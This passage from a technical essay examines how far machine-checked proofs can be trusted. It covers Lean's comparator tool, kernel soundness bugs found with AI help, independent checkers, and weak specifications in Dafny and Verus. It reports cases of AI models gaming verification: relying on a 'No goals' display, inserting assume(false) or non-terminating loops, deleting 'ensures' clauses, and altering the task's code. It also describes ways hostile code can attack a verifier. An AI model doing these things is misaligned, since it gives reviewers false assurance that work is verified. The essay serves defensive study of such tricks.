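| comparator | Altered statements and definitions; hostile code during the build; a bug in one kernel that another kernel lacks | The challenge file and its imports; the sandbox; comparator itself; Lean's logic |

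Automated systems sometimes use a weaker signal than the one in the first row. Gittis (2025) trained a model that reached 99.83% on miniF2F, and every one of its proofs relied on the same fault. The training setup counted a proof as successful when Lean's panel showed "No goals", which means that the tactics had nothing left to do. But the kernel had rejected these proofs, with an error message beside each theorem's name.

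The axiom listing can itself be wrong. It runs inside the same copy of Lean that has just executed the submission's code, so hostile code can change what the command prints. The command has also had ordinary bugs. Rute knew of two cases in which it gave a misleading answer, though lean4checker would have rejected both proofs. The listing is therefore more reliable after a replay.

Replay alone is not enough either, because it shows only that the kernel accepts whatever the stored files contain, and a file with no theorems passes. The tool also reads the stored files without validating their format, so a determined attacker can forge them. The manual still recommends running the tool automatically on every change to a project, because it uses few resources and stops simple attacks.

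### How comparator works

Comparator needs two files. This pair comes from a small example by Böving, who developed the tool. The reviewer's side writes the challenge file:

```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry
```

The submitter provides a solution file with the same theorem and a proof:

```
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

The `sorry` in the challenge file is intentional, because that file only specifies the statement to be proved. A third file names the theorems to check and the axioms that a proof may use.

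According to *Comparator*, the documentation for Lean's tool of the same name, the tool builds and exports the challenge with the same precautions as the solution, even though the challenge is trusted. It then compares the two files and checks the axioms and the proof. For submissions that may be hostile, the manual calls for the `--paranoid` option, which runs several independently written kernels instead of only the official one.

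The sandbox lets code that runs while Lean builds the solution read the computer's files, but blocks almost all writes outside the project's build folder. Without it, that code could replace the theorem in the challenge file with an easier one, or tamper with Lean itself.

The build still produces files that hostile code may have forged, so comparator does not load them. Lean stores compiled files as images of its own memory and follows the addresses in them without checking, so a forged file could take control of the program that opens it. When Rute (2025) asked about the design in *FRO's new verifier*, Böving explained that an attacker who took over the verifier could make it print "accept". A separate, sandboxed program therefore reads the files and writes out the proof as plain data. If a forged file takes over that program, it can at worst send bad data, which comparator treats as an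 unproven claim anyway. This separation also protected comparator from a kernel bug that Lean fixed in July 2026. An attack needed hostile code in the same process as the kernel, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains. Exporting the proof also makes it easy to check it with several kernels.

This procedure deals with each of the earlier problems. A redefined `+` fails the comparison of definitions, while `sorry`, added axioms and native evaluation fail the axiom check unless the reviewer has permitted them. Comparator seems to address the `apply?` defect, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it does not. As Böving points out, comparator looks for the theorem in the compiled output, so it does not accept a theorem that is missing there.

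### Using comparator in practice

Comparator compares statements symbol by symbol, so it can reject an honest solution whose statement means the same as the original but has a slightly different internal form. Such a false rejection wastes time but doesn't let a bad proof through. The team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover had this problem even with its own, more lenient comparison, because a standard line at the top of a file sometimes changed the form of the statement. The team inspected those cases by hand.

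Comparator can also be slow. In October 2025, it took 20 seconds to check a proof of an Erdős problem on Böving's machine. That is acceptable for a final verdict but slow for training an AI prover, which may need to check every attempt. Several people asked for a faster mode that would accept Mathlib's proofs without checking them. Böving resisted because "comparator accepted it" would then have two meanings.

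The documentation also assumes that nobody has compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, since the solution's code might already have altered the challenge. Alexeev objected that he compiles his files constantly while he works on Erdős problems. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (2025), Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. He also argued that comparator is worth using even if a user can't meet this condition, because the attacks it guards against are very sophisticated. That is sensible for an author's own work, but a reviewer who receives a stranger's file has less reason to relax the rule, and a fresh machine is easy to obtain.

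Few people seem to have used comparator at the end of 2025. Neither Alexeev nor the Seed-Prover team had, and the team routinely checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and axioms. Lean has since made comparator a standard command, `lake comparator`, but Xena noted in November 2026 that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's large release of mathematical results.

### Where the challenge file comes from

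Comparator only compares the solution with the challenge, so its verdict is no more reliable than the challenge file. Ideally, someone writes that file before any proof exists. A benchmark can arrange this, and Lean's own benchmark, lean-eval, keeps the challenge separate from the files a solver may edit.

Many AI proofs arrive without a challenge. Böving warned that having a program extract one from the submission is an easy way to go wrong, since the trusted file would then come from the untrusted source. Rute proposed that the reviewer restate the theorem independently and use the submitted result to prove the restatement. This proof should fail if the two versions differ in an important way. The method works best for theorems with short statements, because the reviewer must also trust or inspect every definition the restatement uses.

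A challenge that asks for an answer may leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, for instance with "true" or "false" for an open conjecture. The solver could fill the blank with the conjecture itself, then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this because the theorem is valid and the blank has the right type. Its documentation therefore requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person. If the answer has one obvious form, such as a number, the reviewer can avoid the problem by putting the answer in the challenge before running the tool.

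An error in the challenge defeats the whole procedure. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement uses ordinary arithmetic and adds no axioms, but it requires a difference to be zero instead of requiring two primes to add up to the target. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernels in an online version of comparator accepted the proof, although 6 was the only one of the 999,998 targets Karazoupis tested that equals 3 + 3. A reviewer could have exposed the error by asking which two primes the theorem gives for 20.

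## Errors in proof checkers and the value of using several

Even with a correct challenge file and a clean list of axioms, the reviewer relies on the program that checks the proof, and that program may have bugs. If a checker crashes or rejects a valid proof, the reviewer only loses time. A soundness bug is worse, because it lets a checker accept a proof of something false.

Lean defines `False` as a proposition that has no proofs. As in the CombiBench example, anything follows from it:

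```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

The theorem is correct and normally harmless, because nobody can supply `h`, a proof of `False`. A soundness bug can make it possible to construct one, and the kernel will then accept any statement the user chooses as `P`, including the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or 2 = 5. People who look for soundness bugs therefore usually try to prove `False`, and we can't learn anything about a bug from the subject of the bogus theorem it was used to prove.

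### The bug searches of 2026

For years, soundness bugs in Lean were rare. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The Lean 4 kernel added features for speed, such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and these introduced a few soundness bugs. Breitner recounts that AI models then became very good at finding such bugs.

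In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel but found some in independent checkers, which are separately written programs that check the same exported proof.

In July, people found soundness bugs in the official kernel as well. On 22 July, the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean FRO, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, in a file that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture predicts that a number will always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a copy of the vulnerability record, adds that the proof of `False`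 underlying the disproof depends on no axioms, so `#print axioms` would not have exposed it.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. According to de Moura, the developers had a fix ready an hour later. The vulnerability record lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected. If that is right, the bug was present in March, when the search of the official kernel found nothing. A search that finds no bug is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is sound, and that evidence becomes weaker as better models appear.

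Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found further programming mistakes. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and the rest mostly add precautions. Two of the five bugs could also have caused comparator to accept an invalid proof if it ran only the official kernel.

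Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on 21 August, fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel's own logic. OpenAI's internal models found one of them and generated an exploit for the other. Three days later, de Moura published a second postmortem, which covered the whole bug hunt.

A soundness bug affects only proofs that contain a particular, usually bizarre, construction, so these discoveries don't cast doubt on every theorem that Lean accepted before the fixes. Only a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal front end, could trigger the Collatz bug or the mistakes that OpenAI's system found in July. The repaired kernel still accepts all of Mathlib, so Mathlib doesn't depend on any of the fixed bugs.

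### How two of the bugs worked

The Collatz bug concerned definitions like this one:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

It defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested", meaning that `Tree` occurs inside another type, `List`. To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, "list of trees", and treats this type and `Tree` as referring to each other.

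`List` takes a parameter, here `Tree`. A type can also have a phantom parameter, which none of its contents mention. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters and checked only what was left. A hostile program could therefore put an expression that broke Lean's typing rules in a phantom parameter and use it to prove `False`. Lean's front end does check these parameters, so the exploit had to bypass it.

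The second bug came from a shortcut in checking whether two expressions are equal by definition, which the kernel has to do constantly. The kernel grouped expressions that it had already found equal. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it would treat A and C as equal without comparing them.

The individual results were correct, but the kernel's equality check is deliberately incomplete. It doesn't try every way of showing that two expressions are equal, so it sometimes reports equal expressions as different. It could therefore report A and C as different at first, then as equal after comparing each of them with B. A crafted file exploited this while the kernel was generating the induction rule for a new type. One part of the rule ended up inconsistent with another, which made `False` provable. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared, so earlier comparisons no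 longer affect the result.

### What several checkers add

The usual defence is to run more than one checker. In a June talk, the Lean FRO (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

Suppose a false proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past any given checker. If the checkers fail independently, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past two of them. In general, n checkers that fail independently with probability p all fail with probability pⁿ. For five checkers with p = 1/1,000, that is one in a million billion.

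Multiplying the checkers' failure rates underestimates the risk if the checkers share mistakes. Suppose each checker accepts 1 in 1,000 false proofs, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that all the checkers share. A false proof then gets past every checker with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the figure for two independent checkers. Adding more checkers with the same weakness cannot lower the probability below 1 in 10,000.

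The bugs of July and August show how much the checkers had in common. The main independent checkers at the time were Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean, written in Lean.

| Bug in the official kernel | Release with the fix | Effect on independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | nanoda did not have this bug, but an outdated version accepted the Collatz file because of another one; lean4lean had the same bug |
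| Mistakes found by OpenAI's system in July | 4.33.0 | nanoda caught all of them |
| Misjudging whether something is a proposition | 4.33.1 | nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean is believed to be unaffected |
| Grouping of equal expressions | 4.33.1 | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Overflow of a memory counter | 4.33.1 | nanoda was unaffected because it does not use Lean's runtime |

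nanoda would have protected a reviewer against most of these bugs. The third row is the clearest case of a shared mistake. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a proof must not contain data that a user can extract. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs could yield different numbers. Before extracting anything, the kernel therefore tests whether it is dealing with a proof. If the test could not reach an answer, the official kernel took that as a "no" and allowed the extraction, and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the faulty test, which the developers had to fix separately.

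Checkers often share mistakes because they share code. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro ported its handling of such types from the official kernel. nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between nanoda and kiota, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as written from scratch. Checkers can also share errors through a library such as GMP, which Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. Older versions of GMP sometimes return wrong results, which can affect any checker that uses them.

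Writing a checker in a different language does not guarantee independence. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website, tests 36 Lean checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Six checkers, written in five languages, accept the same invalid proof about a nested type. Two pairs among the six appear from their names to be variants of the same program, which would leave four separate designs with the same fault. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. The other 27 accept none, but this is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because the tests are public and many of them reproduce bugs that checker developers already know about.

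The arithmetic also assumes that the false proof was not designed to pass, but the Collatz file was. The official kernel did not inspect a certain expression. The outdated version of nanoda did inspect it, but had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections (expressions that extract one component of a larger object). The file exploited both bugs by placing an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel did not inspect it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

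When someone deliberately searches for checker bugs, the relevant probability is the chance that a checker contains any bug the searcher can find and use. This is much higher than the chance that an ordinary mistake triggers a bug. If it is 10% for each of two checkers, the chance that both have a usable bug is 1%, even if the bugs are independent. A second checker still helps a great deal, since the searcher needs two bugs and a proof that triggers both, but the chance of failure is nowhere near as low as one in a million. The protection also depends on running current versions. The version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz file was only a week old, and the version with the fix rejects it.

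When checkers disagree, someone has to find the step on which they differ and work out which of them is right, because a majority vote is unreliable. On the bug about propositions, the official kernel and nanoda were both wrong, and lean4lean was apparently right. But lean4lean also wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid tests, so a lone rejection can be a mistake too. The Arena also includes 30 corner cases for which it accepts either verdict, because they are not known to affect soundness.

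Running extra checkers takes a modest amount of processor time for most projects. The Arena measured about 34 minutes for the official kernel to check Mathlib and 16 minutes for nanoda. Very large AI-generated proofs are harder to check this way. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to external checkers does not scale to developments with tens of millions of lines.

### Kernels with a proof of correctness

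Testing and independent checkers can reveal bugs, but neither can show that none remain. That requires a proof that the checker never accepts a false statement. Carneiro has been working on such a proof for lean4lean for several years. The proof relies on properties of Lean's type theory that he thought he had proved until he found an error in the argument. His proof that Lean is consistent does not rely on those properties. The lean4lean project has already found one soundness bug, but its proof did not cover inductive types such as `Tree` in time to prevent the Collatz bug.

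In October 2026, de Moura announced the first completed proof of this kind, for a kernel called con-leche. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

A model translates each Lean type into a set and each object of that type into an element of the set. A proof of a proposition therefore becomes an element of the proposition's set. `False` becomes the empty set, so a file containing a proof of `False` cannot have a model, because the proof would have to be an element of the empty set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept such a file if the theorem is correct and the program runs as written.

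The set theory involved is slightly stronger than ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, each containing the one before, and the sets that represent the higher levels have to be enormous. Con-leche follows Carneiro's model, which adds inaccessible cardinals to ZFC, infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach them. ZFC cannot prove that they exist, unless it is inconsistent. Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of them. That condition is an assumption, though most mathematicians would regard it as safe. Hales notes that a 1997 paper by B. Werner had already established a similar correspondence between set theory and a relative of Lean's logic.

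The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the program's verdict also depends on Lean's compiler translating that code correctly and on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and handles large numbers. The memory bug fixed in August shows that this is a real concern. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's algorithm. The result, con-ron, runs without Lean's compiler or runtime. If both kernels accept a proof, an error in one compiler or runtime is unlikely to be the reason, because the other would have to contain a matching error.

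Con-ron adds less protection against a mistake in the statement of con-leche's theorem, because both kernels would inherit it. A reviewer therefore has to check that statement like any other.

Both kernels also depend on the exported file and the code that reads it. Besides the proof, the file includes, for example, rules for computing with each new type, which a checker has to derive for itself and compare with those in the file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes an easy mistake in which a checker compares the supplied rules with themselves, so it accepts any rules, including ones that allow a proof of `False`. The theorem about con-leche excludes such errors in its checking algorithm, but it cannot show that the file contains the theorem the reviewer cares about, which is what comparator checks.

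In the Arena, con-leche gives no wrong verdicts. It leaves three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones undecided. This is safe, but a reviewer whose proof is left undecided has to rely on other kernels.

### Whether the argument is circular

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. Con-leche exists because people no longer fully trusted that kernel, so relying on the kernel's check looks circular.

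Con-leche's correctness proof would be circular if it were meant to establish Lean's reliability without assumptions. No proof can do that, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. Any proof of Lean's reliability therefore has to assume something that Lean cannot prove, which here is the consistency of the set theory. If Con-leche accepted its own correctness proof, that would add little assurance, since an unsound checker might accept the proof too.

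The practical argument is stronger. A hostile submitter who knows of a bug in the official kernel can build a proof around it, but if con-leche checks the proof, the submitter needs a bug in con-leche itself. If con-leche's algorithm has a soundness bug, its correctness theorem is false, and the official kernel must have wrongly accepted the proof of that theorem. That proof was finished before the submitter's file arrived, so the submitter cannot change it, and anyone can recheck it with other programs. The Arena includes a test named con-leche, apparently an export of the project, which 27 of the 36 checkers accept. Most of the others declined it or ran out of time.

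Those 27 checkers are not fully independent, and the AI that wrote the correctness proof could in principle have happened to find a mistake they share. But a reviewer now has to worry about one fixed proof that many people can study, and much less about how the algorithm will respond to every future submission. In November, mathematicians relied on con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

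### The objection to large kernels

Some specialists think that Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson (2026), who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, argued this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* a few days after the Collatz file appeared. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones, and any mistake in those rules can make it unsound. Isabelle starts from a much smaller logic. Its developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from that logic and prove that the constructions behave as they should. A mistake in a construction can make it fail but cannot lead to a contradiction.

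Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He prefers an older design in which theorems are a protected data type that other code can create only by calling the kernel's inference rules. The system then doesn't need to keep the proof, which saves a great deal of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just missed one too. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car that also fails to start when needed. For anyone who cares most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, which is a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.

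His point about the size of the kernel is good. Nested types caused the Collatz bug, and several other fixes that summer concerned inductive types. Breitner has since shown that the alternative is feasible in Lean. His tool lean-inductive-models constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the rules the kernel would otherwise accept without proof. The tool also catches both known exploits of the bug in the grouping of equal expressions. The Arena's checker ind-models, which appears to use it, needs only about 7% more processor time than the official kernel to check Mathlib. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the danger of nested types. The bookkeeping is intricate, but the theory always seemed plausible to him.

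The case against stored proofs is weaker. Two days after Paulson's article, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every further bug that OpenAI's system had found in the official kernel. These results show that running nanoda would have protected a reviewer from proofs that relied on those bugs. They don't show that running a second checker reveals unknown bugs, because people already knew about each bug when they tested nanoda on it.

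Stored proofs also matter if the submitter may be hostile. In Paulson's preferred design, the programming language prevents other code from forging a theorem. But hostile code may be able to alter the program's memory directly, and without a stored proof there is nothing to recheck on a clean machine. De Moura, responding to a proposal to restrict what programs inside Lean can do, argued that the kernel must reject bad input on its own and in its own process, and that stored proofs make this separation possible. Paulson's design may well be safer than Lean's for proofs from a trusted colleague, but when a file comes from a stranger, being able to recheck the proof elsewhere justifies the memory needed to store it.

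### Trusting a solver

Dafny and Verus depend on an SMT solver, a much larger program than any of these kernels. The solver looks for values that make a formula false, and if it reports that there are none, the tool accepts the code. A soundness bug in the solver makes it report that there are none when such values exist. One wrong answer can affect the verification of other code, because Dafny and Verus rely on a function's specification wherever other code calls it. If the solver wrongly accepts a function whose postcondition is impossible, the tool can prove anything about the code that runs after a call to that function.

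If the solver finds values that make the formula false, anyone can substitute them and check the result. If it reports that no such values exist, the user has to trust the solver unless it also produces a certificate, a record of reasoning that a small program can check.

For example, the function `octuple` from the first section multiplies x by eight, and its precondition guarantees x ≤ 15. To rule out an overflow at the upper end, the solver has to show that no such x gives a result of 128 or more. The certificate can be a single instruction to multiply x ≤ 15 by 8. This gives 8x ≤ 120, which contradicts 8x ≥ 128. The checker only has to multiply and compare. It does not depend on how the solver found the number 8, so a bug in the solver's search cannot make it accept a wrong answer.

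Lean already checks solver certificates in `bv_decide`, but this is harder for Dafny and Verus, whose formulas involve arrays, functions and statements about infinitely many values. The solver also rewrites a formula extensively before solving it, and the certificate has to justify every rewriting step. Existing checkers do not cover every method that solvers use.

A complete certificate would let a small checker replace the solver in the trusted base, but the translation from program to formula would still have to be trusted. If the translation adds contradictory background facts, no values can satisfy the formula, and the solver's answer and its certificate are both correct. Running a second solver would not catch this error either, because it receives the same formula.

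## Verified programs: missing, weak and bypassed specifications

Dafny and Verus accept programs whose specifications are missing or nearly empty, and even a solver that makes no mistakes doesn't help with this.

Specifications deserve more of a reviewer's attention now that AI can produce proofs cheaply. In *VeriContest* (2026), Xie, Pawagi and colleagues collected about a thousand programming-competition problems with Verus specifications. Given the specification and the code, the best of ten AI models produced an accepted proof for 13.8% of the problems on its first attempt. A few months later, in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues restated the specifications as Lean theorems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agents could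 retry and the proofs were in Lean, but finding a proof is no longer the hard part of these tasks.

### One task, three specifications

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. Here are two Dafny methods that claim to do it:

```
method Unspecified(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{ m := 0; }

method Weak(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
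  ensures m >= 0
{ m := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts both, although both return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. `Unspecified` has no postcondition, so Dafny checks things such as whether the code terminates and stays within the list, but not whether it returns the largest number. `Weak` has a postcondition, but any non-negative answer meets it. A correct program would also violate it for the list −3, −1, because the largest number is negative.

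An adequate version needs two postconditions:

```
method Adequate(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= m
  {
    if nums[k] > m { m := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
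  }
}
```

The postconditions require the result to be in the list and no element to exceed it. The `invariant` lines are proof hints. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. The last invariant is that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `k` elements. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers every element.

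For a method that should return the largest number in a list, the specification "no element exceeds the result" would be too weak alone. A method could add 1 to the largest number, returning 8 for 5, 3, 7. In Rust, where a 32-bit integer has a maximum value, a method could ignore the list and always return 2,147,483,647. "The result is in the list" is also too weak alone, because a method could return the first element every time.

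Together, the two conditions determine the answer. If m and m′ both meet them, then m′ is in the list, so m′ ≤ m. By the same argument, m ≤ m′, so the two are equal. For any task with a single right answer, a reviewer can use Dafny to try to prove that any two outputs that meet the postcondition for the same input are equal. If the proof fails, the postcondition may be too weak. Even if it succeeds, the postcondition may still specify the wrong answer, as `ensures m == 0` does.

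Preconditions need checking too. The precondition `|nums| > 0` is reasonable because an empty list has no largest number. But with `requires |nums| == 1`, a method that returns the first element would satisfy both postconditions of `Adequate`. With a precondition that no input can meet, any terminating method would pass.

A specification can also repeat the program's own mistake. This function looks like a definition of the largest number:

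```
function Largest(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0
  else if s[0] > Largest(s[1..]) then s[0]
  else Largest(s[1..])
}
```

`Largest` compares each element with the largest of the rest and uses 0 for the empty list, so for −3, −1 it gives 0 instead of −1. Programs that find a maximum often have the same bug because they start the running maximum at 0, and a program with that bug satisfies `ensures m == Largest(nums)`. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* that specifications in existing benchmarks sometimes repeat an implementation of the algorithm.

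### How often a postcondition is missing

The largest-number task and the list 5, 3, 7 come from *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), in which Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured how misleading an acceptance rate can be. They sorted generated Dafny programs into three levels. A program reaches Level 1 if Dafny accepts it, Level 2 if it also has at least one `ensures` clause, and Level 3 if at least one of those clauses mentions a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file.

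They applied this to a pipeline that Yue Li and co-authors described in 2025, in which a model writes a Dafny program and Dafny translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in three sets of coding tasks. The table gives levels 2 and 3 as shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
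|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: Dafny accepts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Level 3: tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is that the model imitated the worked example in the pipeline's prompt. That example contains a method without a postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements, which work like tests. Dafny assumes during verification that an `expect` statement is true, and checks it only when the program runs. So Dafny had proved that the code would terminate and avoid certain crashes, but had only assumed that the tests would pass.

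Most of these programs worked anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6% passed the standard tests, but only 1,270 of the 1,640 passed a stricter set called HumanEval+. Dafny had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 accepted programs, more than a fifth, failed the stricter tests.

The 1.9% figure doesn't estimate how many programs had a meaningful specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn that their Level 3 check looks only for a name, so a useful postcondition written directly in the method can fail it. `Adequate` would fail because its postconditions state the requirement without naming a predicate. `ensures m == Largest(nums)` would pass if `Largest` were in a separate file, and so would a predicate defined as always true. Level 2 provides a firmer bound. Because 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, at most 5.3% can have had an adequate one. These figures don't show how often a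 model omits a postcondition when asked to write one, because the pipeline's prompt didn't ask for any.

### Structurally sound programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues also built a pipeline, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the Level 3 check. In their Rust experiments, they counted a program as fully verified only if every component had an accepted proof and passed this check.

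Some of those programs still failed hidden tests, which were not available to the pipeline. On MBPP-Rust, a set of short programming exercises, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed.

If a program provably meets its specification and everything around it works, a wrong answer means that the specification either allowed that answer or excluded that input. But a test can also fail because, for example, the translation from Dafny to Rust has an error, the expected answer is wrong, or the program runs too slowly. Vempaty and colleagues therefore treat these rates as a proxy for weak specifications and do not rank the possible causes.

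Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification, because a correct program may have a postcondition that would also allow a wrong one. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's specification checks, which require a precondition equivalent to the reference and a postcondition that accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Some of the other 781 may have failed only because of a harmless difference in the precondition. Even so, the result suggests that the 14.8% understates how many specifications were inadequate.

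### Escape hatches

A program can have an adequate specification and an accepted proof that doesn't establish it. Here is the same task in Verus:

```
fn largest(nums: Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
    requires nums.len() > 0,
    ensures
        nums@.contains(m),
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < nums.len() ==> nums[i] <= m,
{
    assume(false);
    0
}
```

`assume` makes Verus treat a statement as true from that point on. Assuming `false` makes every statement provable, so Verus accepts both postconditions and reports no errors, although the function always returns 0.

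Escape hatches such as `assume` are language features that make a verifier accept a fact without proof. In Verus, `admit` accepts whatever remains to be proved at that point, `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's postcondition without checking its body, and `axiom` does the same for a lemma. In Dafny, the attributes `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` can also bypass proof obligations.

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers need escape hatches to state facts about hardware, libraries and other things outside the verified code. For a self-contained task, a reviewer can forbid them, as Xie and colleagues did for every proof in VeriContest with Verus's `--no-cheating` option. A large system may need some trusted facts, so the reviewer has to read each one and decide whether to believe it.

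Searching the file for suspicious words is unreliable. Strelbytska and colleagues' checks catch tricks such as importing `admit` under the name `shh`, so that the usual call never appears, and using a macro (code that expands into other code) to produce `assume(false)`.

One trick used no escape hatch at all. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a function that computes a running maximum, into which a model inserted this line just before the result:

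```
loop { assert(true); }
```

The loop never ends, so the function never returns. Verus counted the postcondition as proved because it concerns only what the function returns. Verus now requires loops to have a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks with every pass and so shows that the loop ends.

### Altered specifications and altered code

A model can also make a task easier by changing it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that this was the most common way models cheated when writing Verus proofs. In one example, a model deleted the word `ensures` from a lemma. The conclusions listed under it then became part of the `requires` list above, so the lemma assumed what it was supposed to prove. The project had to remove such proofs from its training data, because otherwise the model would cheat more and more.

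A model can also leave the specification alone and change the program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model was supposed to add loop invariants to an existing program. It changed the line `b := a + 1` to `b := a`, so the verifier checked the changed program instead of the original.

Neither change shows up in the verifier's output, so a reviewer can detect them only by comparing the submission with the original task. Comparator needs a challenge file for the same reason.

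Bursuc and colleagues built a benchmark for "vericoding", which means generating verified code from a formal specification. It prevents most changes to the specification by giving the model a file with marked gaps and inserting the model's answers there. A script also searches the answers for bypasses such as `assume(false)`, and for attempts to replace a postcondition with `ensures true`. They note that a model could still comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but they report that no model tried this.

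Gaps are harder to mark when a proof consists of hints scattered through the code, as in `Adequate`. DafnyPro therefore lets the model rewrite the whole file. It then uses Dafny's parser to remove the invariants, assertions and other hints, and requires the rest to match the original program exactly. According to Banerjee and colleagues, some earlier results were partly too high because they relied on simpler checks that missed cases.

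Strelbytska and colleagues combine two checks on the AI prover's output. The first is a structural comparison that allows new lemmas but requires every function signature, precondition, postcondition, definition and line of executable code from the task to be unchanged. The prover could still write `admit` inside a new lemma, so the second check rejects any escape hatch that wasn't in the original task, while still allowing the original's trusted facts. They also run the prover under a separate user account so that it cannot approve its own work.

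The comparison has to include definitions, as with `+` in Lean, because a submission could keep the postcondition `m == Largest(nums)` but change `Largest` to return 0 for every list.

For their Lean version of VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem statement and the generated code around it to match their own copy byte for byte. They allowed only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecked every accepted proof from scratch in a clean copy of the project.

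### Faithful solutions to flawed tasks

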